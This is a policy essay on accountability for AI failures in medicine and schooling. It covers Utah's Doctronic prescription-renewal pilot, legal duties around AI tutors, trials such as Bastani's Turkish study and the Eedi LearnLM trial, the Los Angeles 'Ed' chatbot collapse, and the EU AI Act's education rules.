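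The officials' answer was adequate for the first stage, but the board was mostly worried about the later ones. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, though the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. The five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, and none was a doctor.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Where the AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

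Doctronic argues that people are also harmed when nobody renews their prescriptions. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. Renewals can prevent only some of these deaths, since many people have the pills and don't take them. But someone who has a stroke after running out of blood pressure tablets rarely has anybody to sue, so a system that counts only the errors of those who act will undervalue services like Doctronic's.

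### Rulings, claims and incident reports

Court rulings would settle some of the legal uncertainty. The most useful ruling would decide whether a developer can use a contract that leaves final decisions to clinicians as a defense when the injured patient never signed it and the clinician had no realistic chance to catch the error. Courts also need to decide what standard applies when an AI system acts alone. If they compare it with a competent nurse or physician, patients will have a familiar test.

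Rulings take years, and most malpractice claims end without one. Insurers will see who pays for AI errors much sooner if they record whether AI was involved in each claim, what it recommended and whether the clinician agreed. They could publish totals without identifying anyone. The national database of malpractice payments is less useful because insurers generally don't have to report a payment made only on behalf of a company. As liability moves from clinicians to companies, more payments could go unreported unless lawmakers extend the reporting rule to cover them.

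Claims data would still miss most injuries, because so few injured patients file claims. Public incident reports could fill some of the gap, especially if they included near misses like the one Hart described. Utah has the beginnings of such a system. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns about, along with how many renewals its AI approved and refused and how often physicians agreed. Incident databases often don't include the total number of decisions, so nobody can tell whether ten errors came from 1,000 decisions or a million. The Office could publish the figures for each stage and each class of drug, and have someone outside the company rate how serious the errors were.

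## Who answers when an AI tutor fails a student

A patient who gets the wrong drug may know within hours, but a pupil whom an AI tutor teaches badly may not find out until an exam months later. She may then decide that she is just bad at maths. Even if her parents trace the problem to the tutor, they will get less help from the law than a patient would, because US courts have generally refused to hear claims for bad teaching.

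### Peter W. and the schools of San Francisco

The leading case is *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified Sch. Dist.* (1976), in which an 18-year-old said he had graduated after 12 years in the city's schools with the reading ability of a fifth-grader, a child of about ten. The California Court of Appeal held that schools owe pupils no legal duty of care in how they teach.

The judges reasoned that experts disagree about how to teach, so a court has no standard to judge a teacher by. Many things outside school also affect whether a child learns to read, which makes it hard to show that a school caused the failure. And if schools could be liable, "disaffected students and parents in countless numbers" might sue them. Courts in other states have mostly followed this ruling.

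In 1978 the California Supreme Court confirmed that school districts must supervise pupils with reasonable care and can be liable for injuries if they don't. A school may therefore have to pay if a pupil breaks an arm while unsupervised, even though it wouldn't have to pay for failing to teach that pupil to read.

Some of the reasoning in Peter W. fits AI tutors poorly. The worry about public budgets is a weak reason to protect a private company. Software can keep a record of everything it told a pupil, and its developer can test it against other ways of teaching. But even a good experiment shows only the average effect on a group, and a pupil who failed would still have to prove that the tutor caused it. Product liability probably wouldn't help her either, since it normally requires an injury or damaged property rather than a low mark.

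### What teachers and tutors answer to instead

Teachers are still accountable in other ways. A state can revoke a teacher's licence, though usually for misconduct rather than poor teaching. Her school can retrain or dismiss her, and parents can complain to her, to the head teacher or to an elected school board.

Parents of disabled children have more power because the federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act lets them demand a hearing if a school isn't providing suitable education. The school may then have to provide extra teaching to make up for what the child missed. It owes the child a suitable education whether it uses a teacher or software.

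Private tutors answer for failures mainly through contract and reputation. A family can stop paying and tell other parents why, but will rarely win damages unless the tutor broke a specific promise. A federal appeals court made this distinction in *Ross v. Creighton University* (1992). It refused to consider whether the university had educated a basketball player badly, but let him argue that it had broken a promise to give him real access to its academic programme, including tutoring.

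The table shows what is left when software does the teaching.

| | Human teacher | AI tutor provided by a school | AI tutor chosen by a family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | The state can revoke it | Only the school's staff have one | None |
| Employer | Can retrain or dismiss her | The school can drop the product | None, but the family can cancel |
| Parents' complaints | Go to someone who knows the child | Go to the school, which may have to ask the company | Go to the company |
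| Contract | Rarely useful against a public school | Between the school and the company | The company's terms of service |
| Duty to report abuse | Personal | Falls on staff who learn of it | Generally none |

Reputation also works less well for software. Parents can ask a neighbour whether an AI tutor helped her son, but the software may have changed since he used it. Regulators can punish false advertising. In 2016 the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games agreed to pay $2 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of making unfounded claims, including that the games improved performance at school. Such cases depend on exaggerated claims, so they wouldn't help pupils taught badly by a product whose maker had promised nothing.

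### When a pupil tells the software about abuse

All US states require teachers to report suspected child abuse. In California, a teacher who reasonably suspects abuse must phone the authorities as soon as she can and send a written report within 36 hours. Telling the principal isn't enough, and failing to report is a crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

These laws apply to people. If a boy types that his stepfather hits him, an AI tutor has no duty to report it, and its developer usually has none either. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they know about, but not a child's account of being hit. A teacher who reads the message has her own duty to report, but if nobody reads it, there may be nobody who has to report it.

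A school may still be liable if it fails to look for signs that a student is in danger. *Recent case clarifies duty to protect students from abuse*, an article in EdCal, a newspaper for California school administrators, describes a claim that a teacher sexually abused a pupil. The appeals court rejected the view that the district had a duty to protect the pupil only if it actually knew of the danger. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a district should have read the alerts from an AI tutor it gave to pupils, though that would extend the ruling considerably.

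In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), a 13-year-old girl's friends had reported that she intended to kill herself. She denied it when two school counsellors asked her, and they didn't tell her parents. After her death, Maryland's highest court ruled that counsellors who have notice of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. Courts have yet to settle whether a school has notice if a pupil discloses that intent only to the school's software, such as an AI tutor.

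Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, can notify a parent or teacher when it flags a child's message. A parent is often the right person to tell about self-harm, but if a child reports abuse, the parent may be the abuser, and an automatic email could put the child in more danger. A tutor used in schools should therefore send reports of abuse to a trained member of staff, and someone needs to cover evenings and holidays, when pupils may be using it alone. If a family buys a tutor for use at home, the developer would have to provide a trained person to receive these reports.

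### Better practice and worse exams

The best-known evidence that AI can damage learning unnoticed comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a study by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues of nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help.

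The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was told to give hints instead of answers. It also had correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the school's teachers. The scores below are out of 100 and combine the average for pupils without AI with the estimated effect of each chatbot.

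| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores. Its safeguards removed most of the harm to exam scores, but its users did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook.

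Bastani and colleagues mainly blame pupils for using GPT Base as a "crutch", by asking it for answers instead of working them out. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked for one, but its logical errors on a practice problem made no significant difference to how its users did on the matching exam problem. Current models would get far more of these problems right, which could make copying even more tempting.

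### Why a teacher might not notice

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought GPT Base was a success. Pupils who used it didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they hadn't.

Exam results might not alert the teacher either. The harm was about 5.4 points, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 28. The average for a class of 30 would typically vary by about 5 points by chance (28 ÷ √30), so one bad set of results would look like normal variation. Detecting the harm reliably would take roughly 400 pupils in each group, and more if the school assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils. A large district or the developer could run that comparison, but a teacher can't. If anyone is to answer for this kind of failure, it makes sense to start with whoever has enough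 data to detect it.

### What human tutors changed

Another safeguard is to have a person check each message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When pupils got a question wrong, one group saw a written hint, and the other chatted with either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor had to approve, edit or replace every message the model wrote.

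The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those where they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji. Most of their edits changed something other than the maths. About 44% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and another 20% or so changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

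After the trial, tutors found only five factual errors, but they appear to have looked only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. That search would miss any error in the other 2,691 drafts, which reached pupils exactly as LearnLM wrote them. The true number of errors may still be tiny, but the people who approved the messages are not an independent check on their own decisions.

Pupils who had worked with LearnLM and its supervisor got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The trial didn't follow pupils to an exam, and the same pupil could get a human tutor in one session and LearnLM in the next, so it can't show the effect of months of AI tutoring.

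Tutors may also supervise less closely. When asked what was most useful about LearnLM, 82.4% of the tutors chose being able to help several pupils at once, but doing so leaves less time to check each message.

### Trials from 2026

Newer trials are more encouraging. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, expert human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people working on questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. AI and human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains. The best AI tutor did better on average than human tutors in five of seven subject areas. One AI tutor matched human tutoring for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

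*StudentBench* measured learning rather than how well people did with help, so it should detect a tutor that only improves performance during practice. But the GRE is for adults who have chosen to apply to graduate school, and a bored 13-year-old may be much more likely to want just the answer.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used an even better check for hidden failures, following 7,200 students over three semesters and measuring their learning with supervised, in-person exams. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved exam results. Having instructors design the tools also makes it clearer who should answer for a bad one, since its designer teaches the students and can change it.

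School pupils can benefit too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of experiments, includes a trial in Nigeria in which 759 secondary school pupils either practised English with a chatbot or had no AI. The World Bank researchers who ran the trial reported gains of about 0.23 standard deviations in English. That is much larger than the gain from having the same teacher for a second year. But the chatbot sessions took place after school with teachers present, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra lessons.

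There is less evidence on written answers. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which reports a randomised evaluation of the Medly tutor for GCSE science, notes that few studies test such systems under ordinary school conditions. Errors may be harder to notice in written answers than in maths. A pupil can check a sum, but if software praises her muddled explanation of osmosis, she may repeat it until an examiner marks it wrong.

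### The Los Angeles chatbot "Ed"

An AI tutor can also fail because its supplier fails. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed. It was supposed to answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages and help improve attendance and results, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*. About three months later Ed's supplier, AllHere, furloughed most of its staff, and the district shut the chatbot down.

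EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) reports that the district had already paid about half of a five-year contract worth roughly $6 million. If it had instead paid $100,000 a month from the launch, it would have lost about $300,000, though a start-up might not have been able to build Ed on those terms.

The district had little prospect of getting its money back. *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot* (Keierleber, 2024) describes AllHere's bankruptcy hearing that September. The company listed almost $2.9 million in property, but nearly all of that was the unpaid part of the Los Angeles contract, which it could no longer collect. Its other assets were $18,000 in savings and a $500 laptop whose password its former chief executive wouldn't share. Those would repay about one cent on the dollar of its $1.75 million in debts,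 before the costs of the bankruptcy. The Miami-Dade district had also paid the company, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud and identity theft (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). They accuse her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million (Keierleber, 2024). Investors lost more than the schools did, and the charges are about what she told investors, not what the company delivered to pupils.

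Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who had promoted Ed, resigned in June 2026, four months after the FBI searched his home and the district's headquarters. He denies wrongdoing, and the authorities had not accused him of a crime, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026).

Taxpayers, investors and unpaid creditors therefore bore the financial loss. Pupils may have lost some privacy, since a former AllHere engineer said the company had taken shortcuts that broke the district's rules on student data. Ed's effect on pupils' learning is unknown.

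### Moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles

Parents who can't sue over teaching can still put pressure on the people who run schools. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for nearly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles suspended access for all pupils for the school year while it reviews its safeguards, according to K-12 Dive. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

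This kind of accountability is quick, and parents don't have to prove that anyone was harmed, but it removes well-tested tutors along with bad ones. The Los Angeles restriction covers devices the district issues, so a pupil with a phone can still do homework with an ordinary chatbot, which is close to the version that caused harm in Turkey. A district that bans AI in school may therefore need more exams and quizzes without AI to find out what pupils are learning at home.

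### Europe's rules on grading and placing students

The EU's AI Act classifies several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who gets into a school or course, assessing what level of education someone should receive, evaluating learning outcomes, and watching for cheating in tests. An AI tutor can count as high-risk even if it never awards a grade, because the Act includes evaluations that a school uses to steer a student's learning. A tutor that marks a student's answers and then decides she should repeat fractions could qualify.

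Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Schools that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Students will have a right to an explanation when a system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them a place. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

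Since February 2025, the EU has generally banned schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. The Eedi tutors often stepped in because a pupil was getting frustrated. An AI tutor in an EU school can't use a webcam to look for frustration, but it could still detect it from what the pupil types.

Grading and placement are easier to challenge than bad tutoring, because students see the result. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The model lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed, and after protests the government abandoned it within days. A pupil whose AI tutor gives her work that is too easy for a year may not see the problem until the exam. The Act's record-keeping rules could help her school find the cause, but they probably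 wouldn't cover a family using the same tutor at home, because this part of the Act concerns educational institutions.
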